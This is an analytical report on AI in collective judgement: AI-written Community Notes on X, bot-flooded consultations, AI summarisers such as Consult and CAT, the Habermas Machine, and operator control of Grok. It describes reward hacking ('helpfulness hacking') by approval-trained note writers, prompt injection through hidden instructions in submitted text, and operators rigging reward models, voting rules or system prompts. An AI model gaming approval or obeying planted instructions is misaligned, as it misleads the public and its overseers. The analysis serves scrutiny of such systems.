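In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, studied nearly 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. Among notes that got a verdict, raters approved 88.8 per cent of the AI notes and 68.5 per cent of the human ones. On political subjects, X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human ones. The median time from writing to verdict was roughly six hours for both.

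Bots and people wrote about different sets of posts, which weakens R Street's claim that this is a quality advantage. Bots only get posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a bot for three months of the same period and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the human notes and 13.1 per cent of the bot's. The human notes had an unfair advantage, because two thirds of them came first on posts that had both kinds, and early notes collect more ratings. Even so, the human rate was double R Street's figure for people in general, so much of R Street's gap probably comes from the choice of posts.

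To get round the timing problem, Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The bot's notes then had an average intercept of 0.21, against 0.18 for human notes. When the same person rated a bot's note and a human's note on the same post, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties, and the bot's note was rated higher in 54 per cent of the rest. I think this is a real but small advantage.

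The bot's lead also varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

Raters complained most often that AI notes weren't needed. They gave this reason for half of the "not helpful" ratings in R Street's data, a larger share than for human notes, and Li and Bakker found the same weakness. The bots corrected jokes, memes and figures of speech. Part of the cause is that X's interface lets a bot submit a note only if the bot classifies the post as misleading, while a volunteer can also write a note arguing that a post is fine.

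People and bots tend to write notes about different subjects. R Street found that people write most of the notes that flag cryptocurrency scams, while bots are three times as likely as people to say that a picture or video has been manipulated. R Street thinks AI has a natural advantage at spotting manipulation, but Li and Bakker's bot had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. Indicator found that the bots' languages and topics reflected how their operators had set them up. The clearest case is Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026. Grok writes a draft and contributors suggest changes, but the feature rejects any draft that isn't in English.

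In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes up to early May. Grok decided which of the contributors' suggestions to use. It was more likely to adopt factual corrections and added context than other suggestions, and it rarely accepted contributors' judgements about policy. The revisions made notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or bots alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

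None of this shows how often AI notes are true. R Street counted approvals, and Li and Bakker measured ratings and the reputation of the cited sources. The Tow Center did find errors, including a bot's claim that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, and raters stopped those notes. But raters couldn't stop a false claim from spreading in October 2025, when a draft by Zesty Walnut Grackle said that a video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread far enough for Senator Ted Cruz to repeat the claim.

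### Who runs the dominant writers

In May 2026 Indicator described the people behind the bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street wrote that the operators' identities were unknown, but also that small-scale operators, often individuals, had built the most productive bots. It cited these operators in arguing against state regulation of AI, which it feared would burden them.

X's September paper and the code released with it showed that X ran the biggest bots itself. In their article *Briefing*, DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026) found that six X accounts produced more than 90 per cent of all AI notes that month and 55 per cent of all displayed notes. These figures are for September, so they don't prove who ran the leading bots in the period R Street studied, but R Street also had no evidence for attributing those bots to hobbyists.

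DiResta attributes X's lead to scale and access. X runs its own models, so it can afford output like June's 240,000 drafts, and its engineers can search X for free, while outsiders have to pay. The daily submission limit also rises with a bot's success, from 10 notes for a new bot to 500 for a very successful one. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the lead, since about 9 per cent of X's notes get displayed, in line with other leading bots and below some of the most prolific humans.

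While building an election bot, DiResta also found that many state and local government websites block automated readers, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker has published what an election official already said. Other bots also rely on journalists and fact-checkers. R Street lists Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact among their top sources. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) saw AI writers as able to support their work but not replace it.

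### Whether this is capture

X now drafts most of the displayed notes, sets the rule that ranks them and owns the site they appear on. It introduced Community Notes partly to stop deciding what counts as misinformation, and DiResta argues that the company has taken back much of that power.

The training method adds a separate worry, because a model rewarded for approval learns what raters approve of, which is often the truth but need not be. Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model could become very good at writing neutral-sounding, well-referenced notes that are wrong. They also feared that notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style. In the bridge example, a model might learn that notes about traffic pass more easily than notes about deaths, and stop mentioning deaths without anyone at X intending it.

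X's main answer is that people still decide. This is a strong defense against outright falsehoods, at least where raters can check the sources. It is weaker against omissions, because raters rarely know what a draft left out or which posts the software skipped.

X also points out that the Community Writer is open source and uses the same interface as everyone else. Outsiders can read the prompts and study the filters, which is more than most companies allow. They would find it harder to build a system that matches it. Miller and colleagues describe publishing CN Grok's prompt but don't mention releasing the model, and X's terms forbid using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model.

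Outsiders also compete to write notes. The independent developer Nathan Young described getting a bot's note published in *World's First AI Community Note*, and in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, the journalist Mahadevan publishes every step his bot takes. Before any bot can publish, it must pass tests on fifty trial notes, including a score from ClaimOpinion, so a rival has to score well enough on X's model of what raters like before any rater sees its work. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish and 19 were still active, including X's own.

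The paper's other defence is that 30 per cent of posts had only human-proposed notes. That figure covers only posts that had at least one displayed note between 2 and 29 June 2026, so it leaves out posts on which every note failed. Another 42 per cent had only AI-proposed notes, and 28 per cent had both. Miller and colleagues take the 42 per cent to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and chose not to write another. Some surely did, but a rater who had never heard about the deaths on the bridge wouldn't have written another note either.

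By Carpenter and Moss's test this is not capture, because nobody has shown that the Community Writer's notes favour X or any faction, or that anyone intended them to. But concentrating so much of the drafting would make capture easy, since a few changes to prompts or training data could alter half of the notes readers see. The best protection is a large supply of volunteers who write about whatever they choose. R Street found that human output held steady at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while the bots' output grew, but its data end in March, before the bots' share reached half. Indicator had already found that volunteers were leaving sooner. Of those who began in the first half of 2023, 63 per cent were still writing six months later, compared with 44 per cent of those who began in late 2024. People whose first note just qualified for display were about 5 per cent more likely to write another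 than people whose first note just missed, so bots that crowd out newcomers' notes could speed up the decline.

R Street proposes letting AI also rate notes, to clear the backlog. Several models trained on past ratings would represent different political viewpoints, and their ratings would count less than human ones. So far, X lets only humans rate notes. If X adopted the proposal and ran the models itself, it would be supplying some of the ratings that determine agreement, as well as most of the drafts.

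## How public consultations are filled and summarised

Unlike raters on X, people who answer a public consultation can rarely reject a draft before the public sees it. Officials sort the responses and write a summary for a minister, and most respondents first see the summary alongside the decision. A faction can therefore send in responses that express nobody's opinion, or influence how officials and their software sort and describe the real ones.

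### The vape consultation

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about its plans to end tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and to make vapes less attractive to children. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) attributed 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, to automated programs. Officials discarded those and analysed the other 27,921. Of the valid respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions, and 69 per cent wanted the restrictions to take the form of a ban.

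In October 2026 Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the discarded responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the study as the first peer-reviewed evidence of automated interference on this scale in a formal public health consultation. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the fake responses answered only three questions, none contained a written comment, and more than 99.9 per cent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose a policy that four in five valid respondents supported.

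The sender submitted roughly five times as many fake responses as needed, since about 17,000 opposing ones would have cancelled out the real majority. The size of the operation helped officials spot it. The fakes did not follow the route through the form that a person would have taken, and many identical ones arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

Nobody outside the health department has confirmed the count. The department did not disclose its exact methods, and it refused to release the technical data Maani and Gilmore would have needed to check them. A social media campaign among real vapers could also have produced very one-sided answers. But it is hard to believe that 90,000 annoyed people would all have left every comment box empty, so the department is probably right about most of the responses.

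The sender is still unknown. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and resembles earlier efforts by the tobacco industry, but they say they cannot identify a source or sponsor from their evidence. The government's figures don't help much either. Respondents had to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 64 per cent of those who declared one supported restrictions on disposables. Officials did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

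A short script without AI could tick the same boxes 90,000 times, although the Guardian called the senders AI bots. AI would make more difference in the comment boxes, where a language model could now write thousands of different, plausible answers. This is a forecast, and the vape data doesn't show that anyone did it.

The attempted manipulation failed. Officials removed the fake responses, and the ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a passage from the Mirror's report in which Maani and Gilmore warn that smaller public bodies may lack the means to screen responses. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

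### Fake comments on both sides

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. An investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

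Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about fifty cents per comment, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The group had hired marketing firms to collect support from real people, but most of the firms invented it. New York Attorney General Letitia James did not find proof that the broadband companies knew.

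One college student in California submitted about 7.7 million more comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. These comments supported net neutrality, according to Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021). Someone who only counted the comments might have concluded from one lobbying campaign and one student that the public was evenly divided.

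It is hard to show that any of this changed the outcome. American agencies have to consider the arguments in the comments they receive but do not have to follow the majority. The FCC repealed the rules that December.

### Template letters and missing people

Organised responses can also come from real people. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26 per cent of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from a template. The template came from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. The senders may have sincerely held the views they sent, so discarding their responses would silence them. But counting each response as a separate judgement would be misleading, much as the 27 signatures on the Lancet letter were. Campaigns can also supply nearly all the responses, as in an earlier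 British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, where they accounted for 665,989 of 668,433. The other 2,444 came from people writing on their own account.

However, a large, one-sided response isn't proof of a campaign. For example, people who would have to pay a proposed tax have more reason to respond than people who wouldn't. An opinion article in The Critic disputes the claim that the tobacco lobby hijacked an EU consultation on vape taxes. It points out that the tax would affect tens of millions of people and the consultation drew 18,480 responses, whereas a 2018 consultation on daylight saving drew 4.6 million.

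That is also why the valid responses to the vape consultation do not represent the public. The form had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, and only some people will work through a form that long. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48 per cent of individual respondents but 26 per cent of the population. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4 per cent of individual respondents but 8.7 per cent of the population. Only 248 respondents were under 18, although the proposals on vaping were mainly about that age group.

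The 79.6 per cent figure therefore describes only the people who chose to respond. Neither removing fake responses nor writing a better summary corrects for this.

### How a summariser works

Someone has to read the written comments as well as count the tick-box answers. British government departments run about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. In the vape consultation, software grouped individuals' comments by the words they had in common, and at least two officials looked at each group and named its theme. Newer tools use language models for more of this work.

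The best documented is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the British government. It works in stages:

1. **Grouping.** The software goes through all the responses to a question, draws up a long list of themes and condenses it into a shorter one.
2. **Sign-off.** Officials who work on the policy merge, split, reword, add or delete themes.
3. **Sorting.** A language model reads each response and marks which of the approved themes it contains.
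4. **Counting.** A dashboard shows how often each theme came up, and officials can open the original responses.
5. **Drafting.** Officials write up the findings for ministers.

The Department for Transport has a similar tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Several language models sort each response, and CAT assigns a theme only if most of them agree. It also searches separately for rare themes. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that CAT has analysed 200,000 responses and estimates that it saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

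A theme that disappears at the grouping stage cannot come back at the sorting stage unless an official notices it is missing. The officials who sign off the themes usually work for the department that wants the policy. In the bridge city, they could fold "the ambulance would have to go the long way round" into a broader theme called "concerns about implementation". Every later count would be correct, but the minister would never read about the ambulance. Nobody has reported this happening in Consult, but officials have the power to do it.

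The counts also favour people who raise many points, because a respondent who makes five points on different themes is counted five times, once under each. A campaign could exploit this by giving its supporters a long list of arguments.

### What the agreement scores measure

The government's evaluations use the F1 score to compare the themes a tool assigns to each response with those a human reviewer assigns. Suppose the reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response, and the tool assigns only A. The tool found half of the reviewer's themes, so its recall is 0.5. The one theme it assigned was also one of the reviewer's, so its precision is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/1), or 0.67. The evaluators then average the scores for all the responses.

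In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) studied the tool's first live use, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test on proposed changes to British disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to individual questions.

| Test | Could reviewers see the tool's answer? | Tool and reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers (F1) |
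|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 | Measured in other ways |
| CAT, live use | Yes | 0.93 | Measured in other ways |

The Incubator concludes from the benefits test that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. Consult matched a reviewer exactly on 73 per cent of responses, while two reviewers matched each other on 65 per cent. This is weaker evidence for Consult than it seems, because each reviewer saw Consult's answer before deciding whether to change it. Suppose two reviewers each change 27 per cent of the answers independently. Consult will match either reviewer on 73 per cent of responses, but the reviewers will match each other only on the 53 per cent that neither changed, plus any they changed in the same way. The design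 would therefore tend to produce a gap in that direction even if Consult were no better than a person. The two test results also come from different rounds, and officials had given more feedback on the themes in between.

CAT's blind test is more informative than its test in live use, because the human analysts and the tool could not influence each other. CAT's F1 score was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in live use, where reviewers corrected its first attempt. The two tests used different questions, so reviewers' deference to the tool may explain only part of the difference. In a separate blind test of the grouping stage, CAT found about three quarters of the themes that people had found.

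The Incubator also tested Consult on responses that came through a campaign website. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 against one set of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with a single reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator finds this encouraging, but a score that nearly doubles between rounds on the same kind of material probably depends a good deal on how the evaluators ran each round.

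People would not necessarily do better. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which two reviewers chose exactly the same themes only 62 per cent of the time. The Department for Transport observes that experts can legitimately disagree about what a comment means, so no tool could reach a perfect score.

### Where small groups disappear

An average score can be high even when the tool misses a minority's argument completely. Suppose a thousand people in the bridge city write in about the closure, and thirty of them, who use wheelchairs, say it would cut them off from the clinic. The tool marks all thirty as "against closure" but misses the clinic every time, and makes no other mistakes. Each of the thirty responses scores 0.67, but the average over all thousand is 0.99.

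The Incubator also checked whether Consult ranked themes by frequency in the same order as the reviewers did. In the benefits test, the ranks differed by only half a place on average, but the Incubator had left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, because small changes in the count can move a rare theme a long way up or down. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the test therefore cannot show whether Consult handled rare themes well.

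The Scottish reviewers used the label "Other", for responses that did not fit the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the 793 were mistakes or merely negative responses, but others raised points missing from the list. The reviewers later recognised most of these points from Consult's own long list, which means the software had found them but dropped them when it condensed the list. Keeping more of the long list would be an easy improvement, although officials already found the sign-off stage slow and tiring.

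Makinson and colleagues describe Consult's ranking as nearly identical to the reviewers', but on one question a minister who asked for the most common concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times.

The Incubator found that Consult was about equally accurate for people with and without a disability, and the Department for Transport found no systematic differences between the demographic groups it could observe. These checks are useful against discrimination but might not reveal political capture, because a tool could treat disabled and non-disabled people equally well while misreading everyone who opposed the policy. Testing accuracy separately for supporters and opponents would be simple, since consultation forms usually ask which side people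 are on.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch such problems. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, promised when it announced the Scottish results that officials would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. But the Department for Transport already recommends making a formal review of the sorting optional and spending the time on the list of themes instead. Reviewers in Scotland, who spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, also hoped to check only a share of the responses once they trusted the tool more. If departments review less as they come to trust the tool, a later change to the model or its instructions could go unnoticed for longer.

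### What happens when a model writes the summary

Consult leaves the final text to officials. A model that also drafts the summary can make errors that theme counts do not capture. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu and colleagues collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had 4,500 people judge summaries of those opinions. They used the judgements to train a program that predicts how well a given person would feel a summary represented them. They found persistent weaknesses across 18 language models, especially in representing minority positions. They also warn that the order in which a model receives the comments can skew its summary.

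Summaries can also lose the qualifications in the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 machine summaries of scientific texts with the originals and, where possible, with summaries by people. The machine summaries were almost five times as likely as the human ones to contain broad generalisations, and asking the models for accuracy made these more common. The study covered only scientific texts, but the same error in a consultation summary would turn "some shopkeepers on the south bank expect to lose trade" into "shopkeepers expect to lose trade".

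A respondent can also try to influence the model by writing instructions to it into a response. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is summarising as text, and it sometimes follows instructions hidden in the material. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden text asking AI reviewers to judge them favourably. No comparable case has come to light in a government consultation, and the Incubator's benefits evaluation did not test for hidden instructions. A tool that sorts each response separately into fixed themes should limit the damage, because a planted instruction would mostly affect how its own response is sorted. A model that summarises thousands of responses together in free text is more vulnerable.

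AI summaries should be compared with those people write, which are not always better; it depends on the task and the model. In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator asked staff and an older language model, Llama 2, to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff's summaries 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. Today's models are far stronger, so that gap is mainly of historical interest. *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that Scottish officials who used Consult thought it reduced bias, because individual analysts could no longer "project their own preconceived ideas".

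The government's response on vapes, which officials wrote, shows how people can handle inconvenient results. More respondents opposed including nicotine-free liquids in the flavour restrictions (47.2 per cent) than supported it (40.9 per cent), though respondents supported regulating nicotine-free vapes in general by 59.6 per cent to 32.7. The government cited "widespread support" for regulating them in general and said it intended to include them in the flavour restrictions too. It was entitled to do this because consultations are not binding, and it published all the figures. But its conclusion did not mention that more respondents opposed including them in the flavour restrictions than supported it.

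The wording of the questions had already partly shaped the results. On packaging, the government asked which of three restrictions would be most effective, but gave no option for people who wanted no restrictions. The strictest option came first with 46.1 per cent, and the government reported it as the most popular, although the two milder options had 54 per cent between them.

### The Habermas Machine

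Some researchers want AI to help people reach an agreement rather than just describe their opinions. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reach mutual understanding by exchanging reasons. Several of its makers explain how it works in a later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

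A small group gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process then runs as follows:

1. **Opinions.** Each member writes a short paragraph giving a position and reasons.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model, called the reward model, predicts from each member's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
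4. **A simulated election.** The program combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. It compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that would beat every other one wins. If no statement does, a further rule breaks the deadlock.
5. **A real vote.** Members see some of the best candidates and rank them themselves.
6. **Critiques and revision.** Members write what they would change about the winning statement. The machine writes new candidates that take the critiques into account, and the group votes again.

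One round on a single question takes about 15 minutes.

In the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was modest, but the machine took seconds rather than the several minutes mediators needed. Groups were less divided after the process than before it. The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of the British population. When they tested the machine with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed the most to statements that people endorsed.

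The machine's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more than that. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary summaries underrepresented minorities. Critiques are a likely reason for the difference, since people could say when the first draft had left out their views. Respondents to a consultation usually have no chance to critique a draft of the summary.

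These results are limited because they come from volunteers in small groups who had no stake in deceiving the machine. The machine also did not keep people to the subject or check facts, so a statement that participants like may still be false. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) object to wider use of the idea. They argue that language models could strengthen informal public debate but should be kept well clear of formal democratic decisions, where it matters that citizens themselves take part.

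### Where an operator could interfere

No one has reported a biased operator using a machine of this kind. But its parts are separate enough that we can work out what each would allow such an operator to do. Suppose five residents of the bridge city use it, three from the north bank and two from the south, and the program has three candidate statements.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
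|---|---|---|---|
| Three northern residents | Close the bridge to cars | Close it on Sundays | Keep it open |
| Two southern residents | Keep it open | Close it on Sundays | Close the bridge to cars |

Under the Schulze method, full closure beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins. The machine is meant to find common ground, but its voting rule will give a united majority its first choice if that statement is among the candidates. A rule that compared statements by the lowest rank any resident gave them would choose Sunday closing, because nobody ranks it last. An operator who could choose between these rules after seeing the opinions could therefore choose the outcome. Tessler and colleagues regard the voting rule as a transparent way to decide how much weight different perspectives get. It is transparent only if the operator announces the rule beforehand and outsiders can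 check that the program used it.

Interference with the reward model would be harder to notice. If just one of its five predictions were changed, so that a northern resident wrongly appeared to prefer Sunday closing to full closure, Sunday closing would beat full closure by three to two and win the simulated election, without any change to the published rules. In the original experiments, participants ranked some of the statements themselves and so could have overruled a bad prediction. If a government used the machine on 50,000 responses, most people might have no vote except the one the model predicted for them.

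An operator who controlled the language model's instructions could also keep a statement from becoming a candidate. If the program never writes down Sunday closing, no voting rule can choose it. The 2024 machine used specially trained models, but Tessler and colleagues say that a version could be built by giving ordinary chatbots written prompts. That version would be cheaper and easier for outsiders to read, but also easier to change. Training carries a risk too, because the researchers trained the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly. Like X's note writers, it could learn to leave out whatever lowers approval.

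The simplest way to capture such a system is to ask a loaded question, which requires no access to the software. If an operator asked "How should the city close the bridge to cars?" instead of "Should the city close the bridge to cars?", the candidate statements would be honest, the predictions accurate and the election fair, but residents would still end up agreeing to some form of closure.

Participants could also cheat. An earlier version of the machine added up scores for how strongly each person would agree with a statement. Tessler and colleagues point out that people might gain from exaggerating there. Rankings reduce that problem, because a resident who hates a statement can only put it last. Rankings don't protect against a faction that enters the group under several names.

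Defenders can fairly reply that human mediators have all of these powers too. A chair decides how to put the question, which proposals to write on the board and when to declare agreement, and nobody can rerun the chair's judgement with different settings. An auditor of the Habermas Machine could replace the voting rule or swap one group's opinions for another's and see whether the result changed. Outsiders can also study Consult's code, which is public. But an auditor would still need the responses and the operator's exact instructions. Maani and Gilmore did not get the technical data on the vape responses. A journalist who wanted to read industry submissions to the same consultation asked for only 13 organisations' responses, so that the department could not refuse on grounds of cost.

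Operators can also ask for more than one statement. Polis already reports where its groups of voters disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) used a language model to write a short set of statements, chosen so that every sizeable group of participants had one that represented it. In a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people felt that at least one of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. In the bridge city, such a method could report that three residents want the bridge closed, two want it open, and all five would put up with closing it on Sundays. The minister would then have to decide in public which of these counts as the city's view.

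## Control by owners and governments

An operator who dislikes the consensus a system reports can change the system's rules, without needing fake accounts. Such changes are usually legal, and some take only minutes. Some are easier for outsiders to notice than others.

| Lever | How an operator could use it | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives) | Tell the chatbot which sources to ignore | The text, if it leaks or the operator publishes it, but not whether the running system uses it |
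| Training data | Add, drop or repeat material that favours one side | Rarely the data, though tests of the finished model may reveal a slant |
| Approved sources | Exclude a newspaper or an encyclopaedia | A change in what the system cites, if someone keeps count |
| Thresholds | Demand more agreement on one subject | The new number, if the code is public |
| Eligibility | Admit or expel particular raters | Changes in the total, but seldom the reason for a refusal |
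| Staff | Replace people who would object | Departures, but not what managers tell those who stay |
| Shutdown | Close the system, or stop publishing its data | Everything, but too late |

Keith Coleman, who helped build Community Notes, said in a conversation published by TED (2026) that X users can no longer earn advertising revenue from a post that carries a note. This makes lying less profitable, but it also gives people more reason to seek control over the notes.

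### The Zelensky poll

In February 2025 Donald Trump claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had an approval rating of 4 per cent. A recent poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology had found that 57 per cent of Ukrainians trusted him, and notes correcting the claim appeared under posts on X that repeated it. On 20 February Elon Musk, who owns X and was then working for Trump's administration, wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix this.

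Musk offered no evidence of gaming. The Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) reports that he quoted a post by the account @amuse, which argued that the pollster was too close to the Ukrainian government and took money from the American aid agency USAID. It is fair to ask about a pollster's funding, but other surveys also put Zelensky's rating between 50 and 70 per cent, and no credible one put it in single digits.

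Musk also had personal reasons to be annoyed. That week he said on Fox News that the Biden administration had left two astronauts on the International Space Station for political reasons. When a note contradicted him, Musk replied that it was false and that "legacy media is NOT a reliable source". His reply also received a note, which pointed out that X's guide lists such media among its good examples. CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) counted nearly 800 posts by Musk in eight days. At least five received a note, and two of those notes were still visible on 27 February.

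An earlier episode gave reason to expect Musk to act. In 2023, after one of his posts about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden, he flew to California to meet engineers in the middle of the night, and they reportedly deployed code to boost his posts (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Elon Musk says he's going to 'fix' Community Notes on X*).

### What X changed afterwards

Eight days after Musk's post, X made two changes to the scoring program, recorded in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025). One was a new rule that marks a note as unhelpful only if its average rating is 0.4 or lower on each side of the political divide and the mean of the two sides is 0.3 or lower. The rule doesn't apply to a note that one side likes and the other hates, so it would work poorly for removing corrections of Musk or Trump.

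The other change, an extra test that X has applied to notes on certain topics since March 2024, deserves more suspicion. Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) describes the test. The program assigns a post to a topic if a note on the post contains a word from a short list, then scores the topic's notes separately. A note can't appear if its topic intercept is below 0.25 or its viewpoint factor is beyond 0.5 in either direction, even if it passed the main test. In X's original design, the topic test could only block notes.

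X's published code includes the war in Ukraine as a topic, with Zelensky's name among the topic's keywords. Before the change, a second model could remove a post from its topic if it was more than 85 per cent confident that the post didn't belong there. X raised that figure to 99 per cent. More notes that mention Zelensky would therefore have faced the extra test.

The change is weak evidence of interference, even though it came in the week after Musk promised a fix and went in the direction he might have wanted on the subject that had annoyed him. X's record of the change doesn't mention Musk, the test is the same for both political sides, and the change covered every topic, including one about the footballers Messi and Ronaldo. Three of the five notes on Musk's posts had vanished before the date of the change. Anyone with enough computing power could measure the effect by running the program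 with the old figure and the new one and comparing which notes appear.

The overall numbers are not evidence of a takeover either. Indicator found that the share of notes that X published fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025, but the decline began most of a year before Musk's post. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) recalculated the scores of notes written between January 2024 and June 2026, and every note with "helpful" status still had an intercept above 0.40. X has since started writing most of the displayed notes itself, which gives it far more influence than the February changes did.

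Musk's accusation wasn't absurd in general, because people have tried to game Community Notes, including through the Telegram channels and the five accounts that protected British Conservatives. But those campaigns tried to remove notes, while Musk complained about notes that had appeared.

### No override button

Coleman told the TED audience that people do ask X to take notes down, and that the answer is "we have no override button". His colleague Jay Baxter added that anyone can download the code and data and check the results. Musk had made the same argument to the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024, three months before he promised to fix the system.

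Outside researchers have run this check. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran X's published program on data they downloaded in May 2025, and their results matched the status X had given in 99.7 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that X wasn't overruling its program on a large scale three months after Musk's post. The data held about 1.79 million notes, so a mismatch of 0.3 per cent across all of them would be roughly 5,400 notes. Most mismatches probably have ordinary technical causes, but a few dozen politically useful ones would go unnoticed among them unless somebody checked each one.

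The check also takes a lot of computing power. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used high-performance machines to calculate each note's final score, and they estimate that reconstructing scores at every moment would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The final score alone would not reveal that an operator had held a note back for its first day, and most people see a post within hours.

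Some of X's decisions determine which ratings appear in the published data. If X refused to admit a rater, or deleted an account's ratings before publishing them, the published program would still reproduce the published verdicts. The public also learns about rule changes only as they take effect. According to the Community Notes code page, the team develops the program in a separate internal repository and exports it to the public one whenever it deploys an update.

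Coleman's statement about individual notes is credible, but it doesn't cover someone who can decide which topics get an extra test. X also keeps publishing its data only as long as Musk wants it to.

### Grok's instructions

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on X. Grok has no raters, so its operator can change its answers just by changing the model or its instructions. Users caught xAI doing this several times in 2025.

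In February, users who turned on Grok 3's reasoning display found an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, head of engineering at xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking and that the company had reversed it, CJR reported.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made at about 3.15 that morning, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

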